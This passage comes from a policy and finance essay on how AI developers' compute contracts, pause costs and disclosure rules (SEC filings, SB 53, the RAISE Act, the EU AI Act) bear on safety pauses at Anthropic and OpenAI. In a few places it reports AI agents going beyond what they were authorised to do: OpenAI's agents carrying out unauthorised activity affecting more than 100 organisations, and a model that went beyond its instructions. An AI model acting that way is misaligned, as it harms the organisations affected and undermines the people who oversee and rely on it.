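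However, the 80% figure exaggerates the cost of a delay. Customers tend to move to a developer's newest model, and many would have kept paying for the old one if the new one hadn't been released. If a developer earns $100 a month from one model and customers move $80 of that spending to a better one, the new model brings in 80% of revenue, but the developer earns no more than before. Estimating the loss from a delay would require knowing how many customers would have left or spent less without the new model, and Anthropic has not published that.

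Some evidence suggests that weaker models hurt sales. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi blames this partly on a period when Claude compared poorly with its rivals. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about data retention.

The training pauses of 2026 were too short and too early in the production process to test the point. A model goes on sale well after most of its training is done. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it was describing its paused environments, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that the model had finished training well before then. A few weeks' delay in training would reduce revenue later, when the loss would be hard to separate from other influences on sales. Anthropic also had ample cash to absorb such a loss.

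Withholding a finished model puts more money at stake because it postpones the return on the training investment. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI still delayed parts of Astra's release, and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch, even though the company reportedly owes Oracle alone hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years.

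The shelved release is the hardest event to reconcile with the argument, although OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, so OpenAI lost only any extra sales the improved version would have brought. OpenAI may also have judged that customers would not trust a model that went beyond its instructions.

### Investors, employees and the cost of incidents

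Investors could exert pressure through the share price. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a stock market listing may cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. According to HeadTopics, Anthropic's 5,300 employees also hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, and each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If news of a long delay cut the share price by a tenth, employees would lose about $23 billion on paper. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth weakens their financial motive to avoid a delay but doesn't remove it, since a lower price would leave them less to give.

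None of this explains the pauses in the table, because Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November and OpenAI has not listed its own. But both companies had private investors and were trying to raise more money, and Anthropic was preparing its listing while it held back RL environments. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), one commentator expected market pressure to influence how long such efforts would last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, took OpenAI's pause as a good sign. She thinks the important thing is that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because someone makes them.

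Incidents cost money too, and a two-week pause could easily be cheaper, so even a purely commercial manager has a reason to pause. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if it discovered dangerous abilities after release. An accident at another company could also hurt Anthropic by turning the public against AI or prompting sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

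This reply works best for moderate incidents that would become public quickly. The compute bill is certain and due on a known date, whereas an accident may never happen, or may happen after the managers have left. A company also can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Other people would bear most of a loss on that scale, so a manager who considered only the company's finances would take too little care to prevent it.

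*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues that nobody outside management can resist these pressures. It concludes that the company's own safety policy, customers, compute partners, public shareholders and trust all now lack the authority to hold up the next training run. OpenAI's management did hold up its largest run in August, which shows that managers can do so, but they also decided when it could proceed. The essay's claim about compute partners fits OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, which gives CoreWeave almost no right to stop the machines over safety concerns.

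### Loosened conditions and short pauses

Anthropic loosened its conditions for pausing in February 2026, as the argument predicts, but before it had taken on most of its present bills. Its large commitments to Google, Amazon and SpaceX began only in April and May, so they can't have caused the change unless Anthropic already expected to sign them. It may have expected to, because deals of this size take months to negotiate and it had already made its first large purchase from Microsoft in November 2025. The policy change may also have made Anthropic feel freer to sign long contracts, because it no longer had a pledge that might leave the machines without training work.

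OpenAI tightened its safety rules over the summer while it had very large compute commitments. It began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and added monitoring for all tool use by Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that keeping its safeguards ahead of the risks included "pacing capabilities when needed". So a developer with large compute bills can still tighten some safety rules, at least in the months after an embarrassing accident.

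The pauses with known dates were all short, lasting from 11 days to about a month. That fits the argument, but it also fits the companies' explanation that they stopped to repair particular faults and resumed once they had done so. Both companies kept some work on hold after restarting the rest. OpenAI restarted its large RL run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental ones. A company eager to earn money would resume in that order, but so would one that had concentrated its limited safety staff on securing its most important run.

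Neither company has said publicly how its compute obligations affected any of these decisions. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September and Anthropic's of 31 August don't mention compute contracts. This omission is weak evidence either way, since a developer would have little to gain by admitting that compute bills had shortened a safety pause. Internal papers comparing restart dates with their costs, or letters asking a supplier to delay capacity, would be much better evidence. For now, the record supports only the claim that large fixed bills did not prevent pauses of a few weeks or the shelving of one release. It can't show whether the pauses would have been longer without those bills.

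Competition could explain nearly all of the same behaviour. A developer that owned its data centres and owed no money would still worry about rivals overtaking it during a pause. The effects of competition and compute contracts are also hard to separate, because developers sign the contracts in order to compete, and the contracts then make falling behind more expensive.

A pause that all the leading developers joined would help separate the effect of competition from the effect of compute bills. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing. If rivals are the main obstacle to pausing, a joint pause should remove most of that obstacle, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. Existing revenue might then hold up fairly well. But many of the contracts assume growth, and payments would keep rising towards their planned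 level while developers had no revenue from new models to cover them. If a developer favoured a two-month joint pause but resisted a two-year one, even with reliable checks on its rivals, outsiders would have their first good reason to think that the bills were influencing its decisions.

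## What a pause costs under different contract terms

Compute bills could sway a decision to pause only if they are large compared with the developer's other losses. A simple formula separates the two:

C = P − R − M + L

- C is the total cost of the pause to the developer.
- P is what the developer still pays for machines that the pause has left without their planned work.
- R is what it earns from those machines in the meantime, by giving them other work or renting them out.
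- M is the value of any make-up right, which lets it use the missed capacity later.
- L is the profit it loses because a model arrives late or leaves the market. This means the lost revenue minus the costs of earning it.

Subtracting those costs avoids counting the same money twice. If a developer would have earned $100 by using $15 of compute and the sale falls through, it is $100 worse off. The formula gives the same total by adding $85 of lost profit to $15 of idle compute. In a training pause, P counts as a cost even though the bill was due anyway, because the developer will have to pay for the same training time again afterwards. The formula leaves out the pause's benefits, such as preventing an accident.

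### Six months at Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give a rough idea of what a six-month pause would have cost. The company earned $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute. By the estimates of Tom's Hardware, at most $2.38 billion of that, or 27%, went on serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The calculation also needs some assumptions:

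- All compute payments are fixed and there are no make-up rights, so M is zero.
- A training pause frees the whole $5.93 billion of capacity, although in practice staff would keep using Claude.
- Partner fees and marketing, which took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, rise and fall with sales.
- If new models come six months late, revenue is a quarter lower for six months.

The last assumption is a guess, and L changes in proportion to it. All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

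| Six-month pause | P | R | L | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops, machines stay idle | 5.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| Training stops, a tenth of the freed capacity serves customers | 5.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Training stops, a fifth of the freed capacity serves customers | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| New models held back, spare machines stay idle | 0.6 | 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| New models held back, spare machines do useful research | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
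| All models withdrawn, machines stay idle | 2.4 | 0 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| All models withdrawn, machines do useful research | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The cost of a training pause depends mostly on whether Anthropic can sell the freed capacity. Each dollar it spent on compute for serving customers brought in about $6.84, or $5.54 after fees and marketing. If customers had bought the freed capacity at the usual price, Anthropic could have covered the full cost of the paused research machines by selling 18% of their capacity. Selling more than about 26% would have increased its profits for the period, because research uses machines now for the sake of later revenue.

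Selling 18% would have required about 45% more sales. Much of that demand probably existed, since Anthropic was already short of compute, but the company might have had to lower its prices to sell so much. It cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak, and a cut of that size on everything it sold in the first half would have cost it $3.3 billion. Moving machines from research to serving customers also takes some skill. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it could be unable to serve customers adequately if it didn't allocate compute well across its workloads.

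If demand were weak, compute bills would make up more than two-thirds of the cost of a training pause (first row of the table). The contracts therefore discourage a pause most when the AI business is doing badly.

Most of the cost of a deployment pause is lost profit. Idle machines account for less than a fifth of the cost, and better contract terms could save only that part. The fixed bill could still leave the company short of cash, because if Anthropic withdrew every model, it would owe its suppliers the full $8.95 billion with almost no revenue. About 80% of its sales depend on customer usage, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), so most of its income would stop at once. Anthropic warned that combining usage-based revenue with fixed infrastructure costs could strain its liquidity and lead to defaults if growth slowed, according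 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The table also assumes that customers return after six months, but some wouldn't. Two customers reportedly supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and losing both permanently would cost it about $3.3 billion in sales every six months. Some customers can switch quickly. Yeni Şafak reports that in August 2026 freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April.

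A partial pause costs much less than the figures in the table. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. At first-half rates, leaving every research machine idle for a month would have cost about $1 billion, but this delay affected only one model, and Anthropic could use the machines for other work.

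Later pauses will cost more because the bills are growing. Anthropic owes about $71 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of about $452 billion by the end of 2030, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO*. If research keeps its two-thirds share, leaving research machines idle for six months would cost about $23 billion in that first year and an average of about $39 billion after that. The $39 billion estimate is probably too high, since the total counts the SpaceX contract at its maximum. Anthropic could pay for one such pause from the $107.3 billion it raised in November, but it had planned to spend that money on growth.

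### The same pause under four contracts

Suppose a developer spends $11 billion a year with one supplier, the yearly average of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. It then stops using the supplier's machines completely for six months and earns nothing from them.

Under a contract with a yearly take-or-pay minimum of $11 billion, a developer that uses only $5.5 billion of compute in a year because of a pause still pays the other $5.5 billion. Using more the following year doesn't recover that money, because the minimum applies to each year separately.

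If the contract sets a minimum of $110 billion over ten years as a whole, the pause may cost almost nothing. If it comes in the second year, the developer can close the $5.5 billion gap by spending about $690 million more a year over the remaining eight years, an increase of 6%. A fast-growing developer would probably have spent that much anyway. But it can catch up only if the supplier has machines available later, and if it does so by moving work from a second supplier, it could fall short of that supplier's minimum. A pause in the tenth year would cost the full $5.5 billion because the developer would have no time left to catch up.

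The developer also gets this saving only if it pays by use. If it has reserved particular machines, it owes the fees for them no matter how the supplier measures the minimum.

Under a chip lease, the developer can't catch up after the pause, because it already has the right to run the chips day and night until the lease ends. Six months is a tenth of a five-year lease, and that time is wasted. The developer still owes $5.5 billion in rent for the six months, plus the cost of the building and at least some of the electricity charges. Six months' rent on Anthropic's Broadcom leases will average about $16 billion once all the chips are in place.

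In a six-month pause, a developer with a 90-day exit can give notice on the first day, pay $2.75 billion and owe nothing for the rest of the pause. But it has no machines when it wants to resume. If replacements cost 50% more for the first six months, the extra cost cancels out the $2.75 billion it saved. The exit therefore saves money only if compute is easy to find afterwards, or if the developer has decided to stay smaller.

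### Make-up rights in gas contracts

Gas producers and their customers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A plant that liquefies natural gas for export costs billions of dollars, and lenders usually want long-term commitments from buyers before financing it. A typical contract sets a yearly quantity and makes the buyer pay for most of it, often around 90%, whether or not it takes the gas. In a later year, the buyer can usually collect gas it paid for but didn't take, once it has taken that year's minimum. It pays nothing more for this make-up gas, or only the difference if the price has risen. The right to collect it normally expires after some years.

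In an invented example, a buyer contracts for 100 units a year at $10 each and must pay for at least 90. In a mild winter it takes only 60, so it pays $900 and has 30 units to make up. The next year it takes the full 100 units, pays for the first 90 and gets the last 10 free. At that rate it needs three years to recover all 30. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the right to those 30 units (M in the formula) is worth about $258, less than the $300 the buyer paid for them.

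The same clause would be less generous if applied to compute. A developer that stopped for six months would use 50 units out of 100, pay for 90 and have 40 to make up. With room for only 10 extra units a year, it would need four years to use them, almost the whole length of a five-year chip lease. A make-up right is useful after a long pause only if the contract also sets a lower minimum or allows an extension at the end.

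Time on a chip also loses value as better chips appear. If the market price of that time fell by 30% a year, the gas buyer's three instalments of $100 would be worth about $153 in total. A developer should therefore ask for make-up rights in dollars that it can spend on whatever machines the supplier has at the time, though the supplier will prefer to offer hours on the old ones.

Compute suppliers also have a stronger reason than gas producers to resist make-up rights. A gas producer can leave untaken gas in the ground and sell it later. Unused chip time can't be stored, so a compute supplier has to honour the make-up right with new machine time that it could have sold to someone else.

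Make-up rights are little help to a buyer whose demand stays low, as American gas pipeline companies found. During the shortages of the 1970s and early 1980s, they signed take-or-pay contracts with producers at high prices. Demand then fell, and the pipelines owed billions of dollars for gas they couldn't sell. Make-up rights gave them little relief because a buyer has to use its yearly minimum before it can receive the free gas. Many pipelines renegotiated, and in 1987 the federal energy regulator's Order No. 500 let them pass part of the settlement costs on to their customers. A developer whose sales never recovered after a pause would be in the same position, but without a regulator to spread the cost.

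### Deferral, resale and step-down rights

A deferral right lets the developer postpone delivery of new capacity. This could save Anthropic a lot of money, because most of what it has ordered hasn't arrived and payments generally start only when the machines become available. Nscale, for example, bills Anthropic only for delivered capacity that Anthropic has accepted. If Anthropic could move a delivery back by six months, it would owe nothing for those machines during those six months. But the supplier may already have paid for the chips, so it would want early notice or a fee.

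Resale and sublease rights increase R. If the developer in the earlier example could rent out its idle machines at half the contract price, it would recover $2.75 billion of its $5.5 billion. CoreWeave's published contract with OpenAI forbids resale without CoreWeave's consent, and a useful first step would be to bar the supplier from unreasonably withholding consent. The drawback for safety is that the most likely tenant may be another frontier developer. The contract could forbid subtenants from training frontier models, but fewer potential tenants would then compete for the machines, which would probably lower the rent.

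With a step-down option, the developer can permanently reduce its commitment at set dates, usually for a fee. Giving up 20% of a contract worth $11 billion a year would save $2.2 billion a year. The option suits a slowdown of several years better than a pause, because the developer doesn't get the machines back. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft has a limited version of this option. Anthropic can cancel instalments of capacity that have not been delivered, though possibly only after Microsoft misses a deadline.

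### Suspending fees for safety

The most direct remedy would be a clause that suspends fees when a government orders a pause or when there is a safety finding of a kind defined in the contract. None of the exit rights Anthropic has disclosed depends on either event.

Under the OpenAI–CoreWeave agreement, OpenAI stops owing fees if a government authority orders CoreWeave to switch off the machines, but almost certainly still owes them if the authority only forbids OpenAI to train. A better clause would also excuse the fees when the order is addressed to the developer.

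A safety finding is harder to define, because a clause that said only "the model is dangerous" would lead to repeated disputes. A workable trigger might be an independent evaluator's confirmation that a model has passed a capability level named in the developer's published safety policy and that the safeguards required at that level are not yet in place. The evaluator would need access to unreleased models, which METR's staff already have at Anthropic. That evaluator could then send the supplier a short certificate without revealing how the model works.

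The clause should also require the developer to hand back the machines for the length of the suspension, because keeping them without paying would give it free compute for serving customers. The supplier should be allowed to rent them to someone else in the meantime, perhaps with the same limits on frontier training that would apply to a subtenant. Adding the missed months to the end of the contract would return some of the supplier's income, but only for machines still worth using by then.

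During a shortage, a developer might not use such a clause, because at Anthropic's first-half rates it would do better to keep at least some of the machines and sell more service. The clause would matter mainly when compute was plentiful, which is when the supplier could least afford to honor it.

### What suppliers and lenders would object to

The supplier's first objection is that it owes interest, rent and most maintenance whether or not the developer pays. Some suppliers have also built for a single customer. Mint reports, for example, that Amazon's Rainier campus is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. The supplier would therefore charge for the risk.

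The size of that charge depends on how likely the parties think a suspension is. Suppose a five-year contract worth $55 billion allows one six-month suspension, during which the supplier earns no rent from other tenants. If both sides think there is a 20% chance that the developer will suspend, the supplier expects to lose $1.1 billion and needs to raise its price by about 2%. If the supplier's lenders insist on assuming that the developer will suspend, the price has to rise by about 11%. The developer might accept a 2% increase as an insurance premium, but an 11% increase would cost it about as much as paying for six idle months over the five years, whether or not it paused.

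Lenders are likely to assume the worst, because they finance the machines on the strength of a fixed promise to pay. thezvi notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Epoch AI explains that the guarantees from Broadcom and Google make some of the debt behind Anthropic's machines cheaper. A suspended fee might not count as a failure to pay, so lenders would want those guarantees to cover it too. If a loan sets monthly tests on the customer's billings, as CoreWeave's does for one OpenAI order, the lenders would also have to exempt the suspended months.

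The second objection is that developers would make false safety claims. A developer with falling sales and too many machines could save billions of dollars by falsely claiming that its new model was dangerous. An independent evaluator reduces this risk, but doesn't eliminate it if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. The contract could also require the developer to keep paying part of the fee during a pause, say half, so that a false claim saves it less. It could forbid the developer to rent replacement machines elsewhere, and exclude dangers that the developer caused by breaking the law or its own security rules. Each condition makes abuse harder but also makes an honest pause more expensive, so the parties would have to decide how much abuse to tolerate.

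An order that stopped every developer at once would be harder to insure against. A supplier can survive one customer's suspension if its other customers keep paying and want the spare machines. In a government-ordered, industry-wide pause, all of a supplier's customers would suspend their fees together and nobody would rent the idle machines. Suppliers might agree to bear the first month or two, but they would struggle to promise more unless the government agreed to cover part of their debt payments.

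## What disclosure rules reveal and what they leave hidden

A clause that suspends fees during a safety pause reassures outsiders only if they know it exists. Two bodies of law could require companies to disclose it. US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about financially important contracts, including compute contracts, but it doesn't address safety as such. Newer AI laws require frontier developers to explain how they manage dangerous models, but they barely cover compute contracts. As a result, clauses that link compute contracts to safety often don't have to be disclosed under either.

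### Reporting a contract and filing it

A listed company must report certain events within four business days on the SEC's *Form 8-K*. Item 1.01 applies when the company signs, or materially amends, a material agreement outside the ordinary course of its business. The company must give the date, name the parties, describe any other material relationship with them and summarise the main terms. Staff guidance from the SEC (2017) extends this duty to subsidiaries' contracts that are material to the parent.

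Item 1.02 applies when such an agreement ends early. The company must then explain the circumstances and state any material penalty it incurred. Talks about ending a contract don't trigger the rule. Neither does a dispute in which the company honestly believes the contract is still in force, unless it has received a notice of termination under the contract's terms. If SpaceX gave Anthropic 90 days' notice, and the agreement was of a kind the form covers, investors would probably hear about it within days.

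Neither item covers a pause. A developer that leaves its machines idle but keeps paying has not signed or ended a contract, and a supplier that temporarily suspends service has not ended one. The form has an item for material cybersecurity incidents but none for stopping a training run. A pause would show up on the form only through its consequences. If the supplier agreed to lower its fees, that might be a reportable amendment, and if the pause led to a default that made rent due at once, the developer would probably have to report the default.

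An 8-K report only has to summarize a contract. Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for non-financial disclosure, requires a company to attach the contract itself to its filings if it is material, outside the ordinary course of business, and still to be performed (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 229.601*, 2023). A company filing for the first time must also attach any such contract it signed in the previous two years, even if both sides have finished performing it.

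### The ordinary-course exception

Renting computers is ordinary business for an AI developer, and renting them out is ordinary business for a cloud company. A contract that "ordinarily accompanies" a company's kind of business stays out of the filings unless it is significant and falls into one of four categories:

- a contract with an insider, such as a director, an officer or a security holder named in the filing, with an exception for some purchases at market prices
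- a contract on which the business substantially depends, such as one to sell the major part of its services or to buy the major part of what it needs
- a purchase or sale of property, plant or equipment for more than 15% of the company's fixed assets
- a material lease of property that the filing describes

The same categories decide whether an ordinary-course contract needs an 8-K report.

CoreWeave probably published its agreement with OpenAI because it depends on OpenAI, one of its largest customers. SpaceX in effect denied depending on Anthropic when it told the SEC that it could easily redeploy the capacity. That position became harder to maintain as Anthropic's apparent share of SpaceX's revenue grew. Oracle has not published its OpenAI contract, although OpenAI may account for more than half of its backlog. Oracle could argue that it does not depend on OpenAI because most of its current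 revenue comes from other customers.

Anthropic apparently filed none of its cloud contracts. Its minimum payment to Google, the largest of the three cloud minimums, is about 13% of its total commitments, so it can argue that no single cloud company supplies the major part of its needs. Spreading its work over many suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on each of them and reduces what it has to publish.

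The insider category is harder to rule out, because Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic. Whether it applies may depend on whether a "named" security holder means any holder mentioned in the filing or only those listed in the table of principal shareholders. That table covers voting stock, and the two companies mainly hold non-voting shares. If the narrower reading is right, the lack of votes that keeps Amazon and Google from controlling Anthropic also helps keep their contracts private. The SEC usually waits at least 20 business days after finishing a review to publish its correspondence with the company, so any letters about this could appear from around the end of 2026.

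### What a company may remove

A company can black out parts of a contract it files with the SEC, without asking permission first, if those parts are not material and it customarily and actually treats them as private. An earlier, stricter test required the company to conclude that publication would probably cause it competitive harm. The SEC changed the wording to follow a Supreme Court definition of confidential information, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2020) explained.

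"Material" here means important to someone deciding whether to invest in the company that files the contract. CoreWeave states at the top of its agreement with OpenAI that everything it removed is immaterial. The removed text includes the sum OpenAI would owe if CoreWeave ended the contract for non-payment. CoreWeave's shareholders may need to know only that OpenAI would owe something. Anyone asking whether OpenAI could afford a long pause would want the number, but that isn't a reason to disclose it under this test.

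SEC staff can ask a company for the unredacted contract and its reasons for each redaction, and can make the company restore passages it had no good reason to remove. The law firm Skadden (2024) says the staff's questions are likely to focus on whether the redacted passages are material and whether the company keeps them private. Skadden also advises companies to request the return or destruction of the unredacted copy after the review, so the government might not keep one.

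Companies can also omit schedules and similar attachments unless they contain material information that isn't disclosed elsewhere. They have to list what they omitted and give the SEC a copy if it asks. A compute contract's attachments can contain the rules that determine whether work continues. In CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, for example, the acceptable use policy and the minimum security standards are both exhibits.

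The filing duty is also limited to contracts of the company and its subsidiaries. CoreWeave published the tests its lenders apply to one OpenAI order because its subsidiaries had borrowed the money. If a separate company borrows to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic, Anthropic may have to file the lease but not the loan agreement, even though that agreement may determine whether the owner of the chips can lower the rent.

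### What the accounts show

Accounting rules reveal the size of a developer's commitments more reliably than they reveal its contract terms. A developer that publishes accounts under US rules must disclose purchase obligations that it can't realistically cancel, that have more than a year to run, and that helped to finance the supplier's facilities. It must give the fixed amounts in total and for each of the next five years. Separate rules for leases also cover those that the company has signed but that have not started. Anthropic's $321.4 billion of leases that had not started as of June 2026 is an example.

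An outsider can use such figures to work out how much a developer owes in a given year. The figures don't show whether the developer can use missed capacity later, whether a government order would excuse payment, or how the total is split between suppliers. Anthropic, however, gave separate figures for its main suppliers.

Suppliers report the same contracts in their accounts as remaining performance obligations. They disclose the total and roughly when they expect to earn it, but may leave out contracts of a year or less and, in most cases, usage fees above any minimum. Most of SpaceX's deal with Anthropic might never appear in SpaceX's backlog, because either side can leave without a penalty once the firm periods end.

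A supplier must also disclose how much revenue comes from any customer that provides 10% or more of the total, but it doesn't have to name the customer, so Anthropic appeared in SpaceX's report as "Customer B". If the supplier is very large, even a large customer can fall below the threshold. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, not through a filing. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the accounts show $34 billion of costs, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. Those payments were roughly 6% of Microsoft's yearly revenue of more than $280 billion, so the rule didn't require Microsoft to disclose them. Microsoft still chose to tell investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its commercial backlog.

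### How a private developer's terms come out

A private developer files none of these documents. Outsiders learn the terms of its contracts if a listed supplier depends on the developer enough to publish them, if someone leaks them, or if the developer decides to sell shares to the public. How much they learn therefore depends largely on the supplier. The public can read most of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with CoreWeave but almost nothing of its much larger contract with Oracle.

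When a company goes public, regulators can see its compute commitments months before the public does. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and it published one on 26 October. For those 147 days, SEC staff could read about its compute commitments, while the public had press reports and SpaceX's conflicting accounts of one contract. A company must publish its registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Readers can then compare the drafts to see which terms changed.

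OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but is not known to have published a registration statement. It later delayed its plans, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). OpenAI can keep the draft private as long as it puts off the listing, and may never have to publish it if it abandons the listing.

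OpenAI's eventual filing may also reveal less than people hope. Like Anthropic, OpenAI buys compute from many suppliers and could argue that it doesn't depend on any one of them for the major part of its supply. The filing will probably include a table of totals, a description of the largest contracts and several pages of risk warnings, but perhaps not the contracts themselves.

### Changes proposed in 2026

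The SEC is reviewing the rules that produce these disclosures and aims to require less. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the commission's chair, Paul Atkins, invited comments by 13 April 2026 on how to limit the regulation to material information. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, a survey dated 23 November 2026, the law firm A&O Shearman describes what looks like a line-by-line review and expects the SEC to finalize some significant proposals in early 2027. The proposals it describes wouldn't change the rule on filing contracts, but the wider review still could. The commission's latest proposal on Regulation S-K, published in November, concerns executive pay (SEC, 2026).

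In May the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, which would make sudden changes harder to see. A half-yearly report covering the second and third quarters of 2026 would have smoothed out the jump in Customer B's share of SpaceX's revenue. A pause of a few weeks would have even less effect on a six-month total than on a quarterly one. Four accounting scholars argue in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The proposal would keep the four-day deadline for reporting major contracts.

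Another proposal would give every newly listed company, whatever its size, at least five years of lighter disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI might both benefit, depending on how the final rule treats companies that have already listed. The lighter requirements that A&O Shearman lists concern executive pay and the auditor's check on internal controls, not contracts. In September the SEC also proposed abolishing shareholders' federal right to put proposals in a company's voting papers. Shareholders have often used that right to request reports on subjects the SEC's rules don't cover, and the cost of a safety pause would be an obvious subject for such a request.

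### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, and protect unreleased models from theft. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The public doesn't see the summaries of internal-use risks or the incident reports, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish.

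The law doesn't require a developer to name its compute suppliers, describe its contracts or discuss its finances. The closest requirement is that a developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. A company that loosened a condition for pausing would have to explain why, and if it blamed competition when the real cause was its compute bill, it might breach the law's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. But this duty covers only the framework that the law requires. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it could weaken a promise in the policy without necessarily having to publish its reasons.

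SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. An employee who reported that managers had shortened a pause to save money would be protected only if the early restart created such a danger or broke the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to closely follow California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator, where large developers must register and disclose their main owners. These disclosures could show regulators when a supplier is also a large shareholder, but not what the developer owes that supplier. The financial regulator's staff are used to reading loan agreements, so this office would be a natural place to send information about compute contracts.

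Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other state measures but puts more weight on independent audits. An auditor could see internal documents that the public never will. But such audits usually test whether a company has followed its own framework, so an auditor has little reason to read compute contracts that the framework doesn't mention. Nothing suggests that SB 315 singles out these contracts.

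The European Union's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how much computing power they used to train a model, how long the training took and how much energy it consumed, and give this information to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They don't have to record who owned the machines or what the machines cost. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and demand further information it needs to check compliance. It could probably ask for a compute contract if it suspected a supplier's access made a model insecure, but it would have to keep the contract confidential.

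Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, commit to more than the other rules require. They send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models, and publish summaries where necessary. Their senior management must also ensure that the people responsible for managing serious risks have enough staff, money and computing power. This requirement comes closer than any other rule to addressing financial pressure, but it concerns the safety team's budget. A developer could fund that team generously and still restart training early because of its bills.

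### Eight questions about a compute contract

The table shows what each set of rules would reveal about a typical contract. The supplier column assumes that a listed supplier has had to file the contract. Otherwise, the public usually sees only a share of a total.

| Question | Supplier's securities filings | Listed developer's securities filings | California and New York AI laws | EU AI Act and code |
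|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum payment? | Often in an order form that stays private | Yearly totals; sometimes a figure for each supplier | No | No |
| Who can end the contract, and when? | Yes, though deadlines may be blacked out | In summary, for the largest contracts | No | No |
| When can the supplier suspend service? | Yes | Seldom | No | No |
| Which uses does the supplier forbid? | Partly; the policy may be an unpublished attachment | Seldom | No; only the developer's rules for its own users | No; only the developer's rules for its own users |
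| Is either side bound to deal only with the other? | Yes, unless blacked out | If material | No | No |
| Does funding depend on growth or revenue? | Loan tests, with some terms blacked out | Yes, but with targets blacked out | No | No |
| Can the supplier get at the models? | Yes | As a general warning | Security practices in outline, to the public | Security measures in detail, to the AI Office |
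| Who pays during a safety pause? | Only by inference from several clauses | Only by inference from minimum payments | No | No |

Filed contracts reveal the most, and their terms can be quite precise. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI defines protected data as any files that OpenAI creates or stores on the machines, which would include a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). CoreWeave has no right to inspect that data to check whether special legal requirements apply. A reader of the framework that California requires would learn only that the developer has measures against theft, and might not learn that someone else owns the building.

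The disclosures required under these regimes don't directly answer the last question. No rule requires a developer to say whether compute payments influenced a decision to start or end a pause.

### A short statement of pause terms

A law could fill most of this gap without publishing any contract. It could require a large developer to issue a short statement about each supplier that provides, say, more than 5% of its compute, with answers to five questions:

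1. Does the developer still owe fees if it stops work for safety reasons by its own choice?
2. Does it still owe them if a government orders it to stop?
3. On what grounds other than non-payment can the supplier suspend or end the service, and with how much notice?
4. Can the supplier read or copy the developer's models?
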